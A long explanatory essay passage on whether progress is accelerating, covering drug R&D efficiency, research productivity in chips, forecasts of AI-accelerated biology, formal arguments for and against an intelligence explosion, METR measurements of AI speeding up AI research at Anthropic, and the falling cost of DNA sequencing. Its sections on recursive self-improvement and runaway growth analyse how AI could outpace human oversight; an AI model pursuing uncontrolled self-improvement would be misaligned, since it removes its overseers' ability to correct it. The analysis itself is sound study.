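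The neuroscientist Christof Koch, then chief scientific officer of Allen's brain institute, reviewed a later book by Kurzweil for the journal *Science* in 2013. In excerpts published as Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year*, he agreed that data about the brain were growing exponentially, but he thought understanding was growing "sublinearly", or more slowly than a straight line. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had posed basic questions about the circuits of the cortex in 1962 that were still open fifty years later, and brain imaging had not yet changed standard medical practice. Koch also rejected the idea of a billion identical units in the brain, because it has hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell with elaborate wiring rules. His examples are specific, but "sublinearly" is an expert's judgement, since there is no unit for measuring understanding.

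Gerald Loeb, a professor of biomedical engineering, thinks scientific discoveries can push a goal away faster than technology approaches it. In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015), he compares neuroscience with astronomy. While engineers progressed from propeller planes to rockets, astronomers discovered billions of galaxies, so the edge of the known universe receded much faster than spacecraft could travel. Similarly, engineers can now put about as many transistors on silicon as a brain has neurons, but neuroscientists have learned that each neuron is vastly more complex than a transistor.

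The analogy works for reproducing everything in a human brain, but less well for building machines that do useful intellectual work, because the discovery of distant galaxies did not move Mars any further away. Loeb himself expected networks of simple artificial neurons to make whole professions obsolete.

Geneticists face a similar problem of complexity. The geneticist's HuffPost article reported that cheap sequencing had brought only modest progress in predicting traits from DNA, mainly because most traits depend on interactions among many genes and with the environment. Twenty thousand genes can form about 200 million pairs and more than a trillion groups of three, so a complete list of genes is only a small part of the explanation. Kurzweil (2010), in *The new era of health + medicine as info-tech*, largely accepted this. He compared genes to lines of code that work only in combination,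 and called understanding the genome a "more daunting process" than collecting it. He still maintained that this understanding was growing exponentially, but did not say how he measured it.

### Fewer drugs for each billion dollars

The drug industry is a better test because analysts can count both its research spending and the new drugs it produces. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues divided the number of new drugs approved in the United States by the industry's research spending, adjusted for inflation. From 1950 to 2010, new drugs per billion dollars halved about every nine years, falling eightyfold overall. They named the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

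The tools of drug research improved enormously in the same period. Scannell and colleagues report that DNA sequencing had become more than a billion times faster since the 1970s. Each chemist could make about 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year after the advances of the 1980s and 1990s, and the cost of testing them against a protein had fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. They proposed four main causes for the decline:

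- A new drug has to be better than existing ones, many of which are now cheap generics. They call this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because songwriters would struggle if every new song had to beat the Beatles and nobody ever tired of the old records.
- Regulators demand more evidence after each safety scandal and seldom relax the rules afterwards.
- Companies tended to add staff and money in the hope of higher returns.
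- Companies overestimated how much basic research and the mass screening of molecules would improve a drug's chances in patients.

The first two causes would reduce the number of drugs per dollar even if biologists' understanding were growing exponentially. Eroom's law therefore measures how hard it is to bring a useful new drug to market, which is only partly a scientific problem.

The fourth cause explains why better tools can make so little difference. A laboratory test is useful only if it predicts what a drug will do in people. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Scannell and Jim Bosley modelled drug development as a series of such predictions. They found that a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a test's results and patients' outcomes could matter as much as screening ten or even a hundred times as many molecules. A company that screens faster with a poor test mostly finds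 more molecules that will fail later.

The decline then stopped. *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), by Michael Ringel, Scannell and colleagues, found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars had been rising since about 2010. It attributed much of the rise to better information for choosing which drugs to pursue, including evidence from human genetics. Companies had also moved towards rare diseases and other areas with fewer good treatments, and regulators had become more accommodating. The recovery was small compared with the eightyfold fall, but anyone who had extended the sixty-year trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline. Critics who cite Eroom's law against Kurzweil are, like him, relying on past trends, which can reverse.

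### The growing effort behind Moore's law

Moore's law appears to be the opposite of Eroom's law, since chips kept improving at a steady rate. But by 2014, doubling chip density every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues calculated this effective number of researchers in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by dividing the research spending of Intel and other semiconductor companies by the wages of highly educated workers.

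This finding is compatible with a steady exponential. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, so that

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

In the chip industry, research productivity fell by nearly 7 per cent a year, halving about every ten years, while the number of researchers doubled about every ten years. The two changes cancelled out, so chip density kept growing by about 35 per cent a year.

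Density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while the number of researchers rose eighteenfold, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more work than the one before. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, each doubling would have taken 14 per cent longer than the last. By this estimate, the industry would have completed about ten doublings by 2014, and density would have increased about a thousandfold instead of about two-millionfold.

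Bloom and colleagues measured something like the complexity brake in an engineering field. Each step became harder, as Allen and Greaves would expect, but companies kept up the pace by hiring more people. Kurzweil's account is also partly right, because his equations included growing investment. His other assumption, that better computers speed up the design of still better ones, looks weaker. Chip designers had vastly better computers in 2014 than in 1971, yet each researcher contributed much less to the growth rate.

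Bloom and colleagues found that the pattern extends beyond chips to the whole US economy, where research effort had increased 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. The number of human researchers cannot double every ten years forever, so a trend that depends on them will eventually slow unless machines take over much of the work.

### Decades of biology in five to ten years

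Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and a biophysicist by training, predicts in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress the progress biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100 years into 5 to 10 years. He counts those 5 to 10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means millions of copies of a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields. He thought this could happen as early as 2026, so nobody can test the prediction before the early 2030s.

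Amodei does not assume that more intelligence automatically brings proportionally more progress. He lists five things that limit it:

- Cells, animals and people react at their own speed, and some experiments have to follow one another.
- Researchers may lack data that no amount of thinking can replace.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow down changes.
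- The laws of physics set absolute limits.

He argues that intelligence can gradually find ways around all of these except the last, for instance by designing better experiments. He also thinks that a small number of discoveries, such as gene editing, drive most progress in biology, and that scientists could have made many of them years earlier. AI might therefore make such discoveries at ten times the present rate. He expects the results to include a doubling of the human lifespan.

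A tenfold acceleration is hard to achieve if some stages of research cannot go faster. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to develop, including eight years of human trials that AI cannot shorten. Even if AI reduced the other four years to nothing, development would be only one and a half times as fast. For a tenfold speedup, the stages that AI cannot shorten could take up no more than a tenth of the original time.

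But Amodei's claim is about the amount of progress per year, and laboratories can work on many drugs at once. Ten times as many projects could yield ten times as many drugs a year after the initial delay, but they would also require about ten times as many trials and patients. Alternatively, because only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval, a system that could reliably pick the successful ones in advance would bring close to a tenfold gain without additional trials. That would require much better predictions of what happens in patients, which Scannell and Bosley identified as the central difficulty.

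Biologists have mostly responded that laboratory experiments limit the pace of progress. Niko McCarty, a biologist and editor, argued in *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024) that AI could not deliver this kind of acceleration unless experiments became much faster and cheaper and produced broader data about cells. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that physical automation is still limited mostly to some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder when animals are involved. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that even where experiments set the pace, AI can improve the next experiment by comparing earlier results with hypotheses on a scale no individual could manage.

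### More ideas than laboratories can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, provides the best evidence so far on how AI is changing research. It surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and analysed 15 million interactions with Google's AI, Gemini. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. In a forty-hour week, that would allow about a fifth more work, which is a large gain for a new tool but far short of a tenfold acceleration.

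About 41 per cent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Hall reports that for about 44 per cent, the main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Among those who saved time with AI, 89 per cent spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking the output, and 46 per cent spent more than a quarter. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system.

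These figures fit the view that faster thinking shifts the delay to slower stages. But they are scientists' own estimates, and the online panels used to recruit them may have included too many frequent users of AI. A growing backlog also doesn't mean that discoveries have slowed. A laboratory that tests as many ideas as before, but chooses them from a longer and better list, could discover more.

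Other AI companies have found uneven use. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions with its AI system, Claude. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used it most for tasks it already did well, not for those they considered most important for discovery. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Even so, 98 per cent of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, though people who sign up for such a plan are likely to be more optimistic than their colleagues.

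Developers are now trying to speed up laboratory work. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Claude designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets. This is an early step in making some drugs, and it had typically taken a specialist weeks or months per target. Claude succeeded with 14 of the targets, and between 22 and 35 per cent of the individual designs worked. Anthropic also released an early version of a shared standard that lets AI agents operate microscopes, robotic arms and other instruments. According to the company's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026), the standard cuts the time needed to connect such equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Both advances shorten the stages before a drug reaches patients, but researchers still have to find out whether a protein that attaches to its target is safe and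 effective in people. For a disease that progresses slowly, that can take years.

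## Whether self-improving machines would produce a runaway

Clinical trials and laboratory work limit how far AI can speed up medicine. AI research depends on them much less, because most of its experiments run on computers. The machines it produces can also do part of the later research, a feedback that drug development lacks. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is the extreme case of this feedback. Whether it would happen depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one.

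### The argument in three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's reasoning as a formal argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues as follows:

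1. AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

Chalmers's argument concludes that AI++, meaning AI far beyond human level, will exist before too long. Every step carries the condition "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so Chalmers was much more cautious about dates than Kurzweil. He thought hardware trends were a poor guide to timing because the missing ingredient was software. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years.

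He supports the first premise by noting that the brain appears to be a machine, which engineers could eventually emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. He supports the second by arguing that people can usually improve a program or learning algorithm once it works. Brain emulation may be an exception, because copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy more intelligent.

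The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, intelligence increases a hundredfold within 49 generations. Chalmers's argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It could use programming ability instead, provided that better programmers can build still better ones and that other abilities rise with it.

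Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument, complained in a commentary published by IEET, a technology think tank, that Chalmers refused to define his terms and that "absent defeaters" excluded anything that might get in the way. The published paper largely answers both complaints. It defines the three levels and limits defeaters to things that stop intelligent systems from using an ability they already have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. A machine that is unable to design a better one would therefore refute the argument. Chalmers considers a lack of motivation, or a decision to stop, the most likely reason an explosion would not happen.

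### When growth runs away

A simple equation makes the disagreement more precise. Let A be the ability of AI systems to do AI research, and suppose that

dA/dt = k·A^φ,

where k is a positive constant and φ measures how strongly present ability feeds further improvement. This is Sandberg's equation for knowledge, in which growth is exponential when φ equals 1 and becomes infinite at a finite date when φ is higher. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes twelve months.

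| φ | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Thousandfold growth takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3.3 years |

When φ is below 1, A grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. In the last row, A would become infinite after 41 months. No real machine becomes infinitely able, so in practice a φ above 1 means that growth accelerates until something outside the equation, such as a shortage of energy or chips, stops it.

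Under the proportionality thesis, every generation makes the same percentage gain. If all generations take equally long, φ is 1 and growth is fast but does not run away. To get a runaway, Chalmers adds a second process, the "speed explosion". If machines need two years of their own working time to design a successor that runs twice as fast, the first generation takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and infinitely many generations fit into four years. For speed, φ is then 2. Chalmers says the laws of physics would end the sequence, though possibly at a level far beyond human ability.

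The value of φ also depends on the scale of measurement, since exponential growth becomes linear when measured by its logarithm. Chalmers concedes that his argument fails on some scales, and he restricts it to those that match an intuitive sense of intelligence.

### Six objections to a runaway

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected machines to surpass human intelligence within thirty or forty years, but *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) gives six arguments that a runaway would not follow.

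Faster chips do not by themselves produce more intelligence, just as a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Chalmers agrees that speed and intelligence are different things. But if a machine can already do research, running it ten times faster yields ten times as much work of the same quality.

Walsh also sees no reason why human intelligence should be the tipping point. Human ability covers a wide range, and advocates rarely say which part of it a machine must exceed. If they reply that humans are special because we can build intelligent machines, they assume what they need to prove, since we may not be clever enough to build one that starts a runaway. This is a good objection to forecasts that a runaway will begin when AI reaches human level. It is weaker against Chalmers, who allows that a machine far below human level could start an explosion if it could improve itself.

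Walsh's third argument, which he regards as one of the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at learning tasks. By 2016 deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech and images, but every advance in the method itself had come from people. That was true when he wrote it, but AI companies have since used language models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models, so Walsh's distinction no longer separates machines from their designers as clearly.

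His fourth objection is diminishing returns. If each gain is half the last, a system approaches a ceiling however many times it improves itself. Chalmers had considered a similar sequence, in which gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent and so on add up to only about 21 per cent, even over infinitely many generations. Producing the generations faster would not raise that limit. A low φ is less restrictive, because it still allows unlimited growth. Chalmers called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thought a 10 per cent gain in ability was likely to bring breakthroughs worth more than 10 per cent.

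The fifth argument is that intelligence may have a limit, imposed by physics or by the complexity of thought. Walsh accepts that humans may not be near this limit, but adds that nobody knows whether it is far above us. A limit would eventually stop a runaway, but it would not prevent one from starting.

Finally, some problems remain hard however much computing power is available. If a method needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, a computer a thousand times faster can handle problems only about ten units larger in the same time. No computer can solve an undecidable problem in general. Walsh acknowledges that much of AI relies on approximate methods that work well in practice, and nobody has shown that designing a better AI system is a problem without good approximate solutions.

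### Whether research gets harder faster than machines get better

The philosopher David Thorstad also accepts that AI might approach human intelligence, and focuses on how quickly it could grow. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Even rapid exponential growth may be too slow to produce an explosion. A thousandfold increase takes nearly 350 years at 2 per cent a year, and twenty years if the quantity doubles every two years. Growth faster than exponential has also ended before, even after long periods. World population, for example, had grown hyperbolically, and a famous model from 1960 projected that it would reach infinity in 2026.

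Thorstad's main target is Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom divides the effort that goes into improving a system by its "recalcitrance", meaning how strongly it resists improvement:

rate of improvement = effort / recalcitrance.

If effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, φ is 1. Bostrom also considers a case in which recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that φ is 2. On his figures, intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. He supports this case with Moore's law, assuming that capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort grew substantially, because chip companies had to keep adding researchers. He concludes that recalcitrance rises, which would put φ below 1.

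Thorstad is right that using machines as researchers does not stop good ideas from running out, but his evidence does not show whether the supply of machine research would grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ones. Suppose each doubling of A takes h times as much research as the one before, and also multiplies the research that machines do in a year by g. Each doubling then takes h/g times as long as the last, so growth runs away whenever g is greater than h. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that h is only about 1.14 for chips. Better chips did not supply more human researchers, so companies had to hire them. But if each doubling of AI ability let machines do 20 per cent more research, growth would accelerate even if each doubling took 14 per cent more research than the last.

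Two of his other objections are reasons to expect a small g. One is that bottlenecks, the steps engineers cannot speed up, limit the whole process, as human trials do in drug development. The other is physical constraints, such as the time it takes to build power stations and chip factories.

He also argues that intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The chess and Go gains are linear when measured in Elo ratings, but every extra 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is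 an exponential rise in the odds.

Thorstad is most convincing when he argues against the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supported the thesis by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over many generations. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer.

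### Signs in the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in economic statistics. Rapid progress in computing can speed up growth across the whole economy only if information can replace other goods and other inputs to production. If the price of computing halves and people buy 50 per cent more of it, they spend a quarter less on it, and the fastest-improving part of the economy becomes a smaller share of the total. In production, computers and software have to replace labour so readily that the owners of capital receive a growing share of income and productivity growth speeds up.

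Nordhaus derived seven tests from this reasoning. Two gave results consistent with an approaching singularity, since capital's share of income was rising and computers and software made up a growing share of all capital. The other five, including the test for accelerating productivity growth, did not. He concluded that a singularity was not near, and that even the two trends pointing towards one would need many decades to produce it.

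His results are good evidence that an economic acceleration was not already under way when he wrote. They are weaker evidence against the kind of intelligence explosion Good described, which could begin inside a few companies and affect national statistics only later. The data also predate the AI systems that now do research.

### How fast AI abilities are growing

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known measure of recent progress. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The best model then had a time horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that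 by November 2026 horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. Public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend holds up well under reanalysis. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

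Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs to do it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the past exponential growth in time horizons may therefore reflect how little difficulty rises over that range.

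The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Chalmers called this kind of gap a correlation obstacle, where programming ability takes off but other abilities do not rise with it. The writer Ramez Naam uses company data to make a related criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He calculates that extrapolating METR's chart at an 80 per cent success rate gives horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times longer than Google found.

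Time horizons are strong evidence of exponential growth in checkable abilities. A constant doubling time corresponds to a φ of 1 on that scale, so it does not indicate a runaway. A shrinking doubling time would, and it did fall from seven months to 3.6. But over those years AI companies also spent much more on computing and found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, works especially well in coding and mathematics. Either change could shorten the doubling time even if machines were not improving themselves.

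### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR examined this more directly at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

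The public estimate relies mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the acceleration is much clearer when the data include unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test.

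METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, does not explain the change. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they tentatively estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot easily assess their reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July.

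Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment in its organisation. However, in an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in its recent gains.

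The two statements may refer to different periods, and an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index. The October figures do show that a company can hand most of its coding to machines without developing AI noticeably faster. One reason, according to Kwa, a researcher who has analysed Anthropic's code output, is that faster coding can at most double a researcher's output if other work takes half of their time and is a strict bottleneck.

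Anthropic's doubled pace is evidence of faster research, but it would point to a runaway only if the pace kept rising as the models improved. In the equation, a higher φ makes growth keep accelerating, while a single increase in k speeds growth up once and then leaves it steady. One year of data is not enough to tell which of these has happened.

### Whether computing power would stop the feedback

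AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as time to think of them. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, estimates how much this matters, starting from a doubled pace of overall progress. Part of that progress comes from larger training runs, whose growth had not sped up, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If research output depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, it grows as the square root of labour when computing power is fixed, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain.

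She infers that AI has already accelerated researchers enormously and that, if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The same figures can support a more cautious reading, because roughly ten times the labour produced only twice the progress, and each further doubling would need another large increase in labour unless computing power also grew faster.

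Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies intelligence explosions, examines each link in the feedback. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides it into three stages:

- More capable AI supplies more research labour.
- More labour increases total research effort, which also includes experiments.
- More effort produces more capable AI.

METR's findings made him much more confident about the first stage and slightly more confident about the third. Progress sped up while the growth of computing power did not, so he thinks the findings rule out the strongest view about the second stage, that extra labour is useless without extra computing power. Computing power could still become a bottleneck later, which he always considered more plausible. He concludes that a runaway "still could go either way". Even without one, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three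 times faster.

In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave evidence for both sides in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That makes a runaway driven by software easier to imagine, since models can improve greatly without ever-larger training runs. But he also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and machines that are good at finding algorithms would still need it to test the ones they find.

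Some algorithms bring large gains only in very large training runs. A method might save 10 per cent of the computing power in a small run and 75 per cent in a run 100,000 times larger. If much past progress was of this kind, it partly depended on growing computing power and would slow if that growth stopped. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this objection to a runaway but expects its effect to be small, because he guesses that companies measure algorithmic progress over periods of a few months, in which the size of training runs changes little. He asks them to publish the measurements. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI and how they divide their computing power. With a few years of such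 figures, researchers could estimate whether progress speeds up when machines do more of the work but computing power grows no faster.

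## How the cost of DNA sequencing fell and what the curve measures

Measurements of AI research cover only a few years, but DNA sequencing, which means reading the order of the chemical letters (bases) in DNA, has a much longer record. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), part of the National Institutes of Health, tracked the cost of sequencing a genome from 2001 to 2022. In that time it fell from $95.3 million to $525, or about 180,000-fold. Speakers and writers often use the curve to illustrate exponential progress, but the cost fell at three very different rates, and the meaning of "a genome" changed over the period.

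### What the institute counted

NHGRI calculated the cost per genome using only production spending at the sequencing centres it funded. Production meant the routine generation of DNA data, and its costs included staff, chemicals, electricity, overheads, the price of the machines spread over three years, the first processing of the data and its submission to a public database. NHGRI left out quality control, the development of new methods, computer equipment and all later analysis, such as assembling the sequence, finding where it differs from other people's and working out what the differences mean.

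The centres reported what they spent per megabase, or million bases, and NHGRI calculated the rest:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage.

A human genome is about 3,000 megabases long. Coverage is the average number of times the machines read each base. They read short pieces from random places in the genome, so they read some bases many times and miss others. At onefold coverage, they would miss about 37 per cent of the genome by chance (e⁻¹), and at sixfold coverage about 0.25 per cent (e⁻⁶). Repeated reading also helps to correct errors, which remain because NHGRI accepted bases with up to a 1 per cent chance of being wrong.

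NHGRI assumed sixfold coverage up to October 2007, then raised it to tenfold in January 2008 and thirtyfold in April 2008 because newer machines produced shorter reads, which are harder to put in order. In October 2007 a megabase cost $397.09, so a genome cost $397.09 × 3,000 × 6, or $7.15 million. In April 2008 a megabase cost $15.03, about 26 times less, but a genome at thirtyfold coverage cost $1.35 million, only about five times less.

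Hardly anybody was sequencing human genomes at these prices. Kris Wetterstrand, who runs the cost tracking at NHGRI, and Jonathan LoTempio write in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that in the early years the centres worked on species such as the chicken, the chimpanzee and the honeybee, and that human projects did not make up most of their output until 2009. In the quarter that ended in October 2007, all the centres together produced about 30,000 megabases, enough for fewer than two human-sized genomes at sixfold coverage.

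Actual projects could cost much more than the estimate. The dog genome, which is about as large as a human one, was published in 2005 and cost roughly $30 million, while NHGRI's estimate for October of that year was $13.8 million. One reason is that much of the work took place earlier, when sequencing was more expensive.

From January 2008, the figures are for an easier task, "resequencing", in which a computer lines up short reads against the reference genome that the Human Genome Project had already produced. NHGRI estimates that this first genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion. Every later genome benefits from that investment, but the curve includes none of it in the cost of later genomes.

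### Three rates of decline

Over the 73 months from September 2001 to October 2007, the cost fell by a factor of 13.3. It halved 3.74 times, or once every 19.5 months. The same calculation gives very different results for the later periods.

| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.15 million | 19.5 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.15 million | $7,743 | 5 months |
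| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $525 | 33 months |

These figures come from NHGRI's website, and Adam Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand reproduce them in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*. Wetterstrand and LoTempio's chapter gives $562 for May 2022 because its table lists genome costs after 2015 against dates that are nine months off. The chapter's costs per megabase, scaled up to a whole genome, match the website's figures.

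NHGRI's chart includes a line that halves every two years, showing how the cost of sequencing would have fallen under Moore's law. In October 2007, after six years, that line stood at $11.9 million, and sequencing was only 1.7 times cheaper. By October 2011 it was about 380 times cheaper than the line. By May 2022 the ratio had dropped to about 150, because after 2011 the cost fell more slowly than Moore's law predicts.

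Some accounts overstate the decline. In *The future of sequencing*, Greenleaf and Sidow (2014) wrote that the cost per base had improved more than a millionfold in about 12 years, which they called unprecedented in any technology. In NHGRI's data, the cost per megabase fell about 130,000-fold, from $5,292 in September 2001 to about 4 cents in January 2014.

### The machines behind the breaks

Until late 2007 the centres used Sanger sequencing, named after the British biochemist Frederick Sanger. A chemical reaction makes many copies of a piece of DNA, each stopping at a random point, so the copies come in every possible length. A dye at the end of each copy identifies its last base. Sorting the copies by length in a capillary, a very thin tube, gives the order of the bases.

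A capillary machine of 2001 ran 96 of these reactions at once and read about 115,000 bases a day, according to *Trends in IT Innovation to Build a Next Generation Bioinformatics Solution*. At that speed, one machine would need more than 400 years to read a human genome at sixfold coverage. Better instruments helped to lower the cost, and Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand add that the centres saved money by working on a larger scale, preparing samples more efficiently and using less of the expensive chemicals. These were gradual improvements to an established method, and the cost fell at a fairly steady rate.

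Second-generation machines instead attach DNA fragments to a surface and read them in parallel. *Next Generation Sequencing*, a review from about 2010, identifies this as the fundamental difference, because a machine could now read millions of fragments at once, up from 96. Illumina's machines, which soon dominated the market, add one fluorescent base to every fragment, photograph the surface, and repeat the cycle. Each photograph records one base from each of millions of fragments, so the cost of a cycle is divided among them.

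From January 2008, the centres' figures are based on these machines. By the quarter ending in October 2011, their output had risen from about 30,000 megabases to more than 100 million. The steep part of the curve thus covers the years in which laboratories made a one-time change to a new kind of machine and learned to run it well.

NHGRI's spending on the sequencing centres fell from a peak of $199 million in 2002 to $60 million by 2020, so larger budgets at the centres do not explain the decline in cost. The chip industry, by contrast, needed ever more researchers to keep up its pace. The comparison is incomplete, however, because the centres' budgets exclude most of what companies spent on inventing the sequencing machines.

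### The plateau and the step of 2015

By 2012 the cost had almost stopped falling. Grant reported in *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* that it rose 12 per cent between April and October of that year, from $5,901 to $6,618. He quoted Neil Hall, a biologist at the University of Liverpool, who had written in *Genome Biology* that "no new doors will be opened by cheaper, faster sequencing". Hall also thought researchers would have to stop promising that cheap genomes would make their work relevant to patients.

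Illumina had few serious competitors by then, and at the beginning of 2013 NHGRI stopped collecting separate figures for the two rival kinds of second-generation machine. Weak competition may have helped keep costs up, but the NHGRI series is not enough to establish this.
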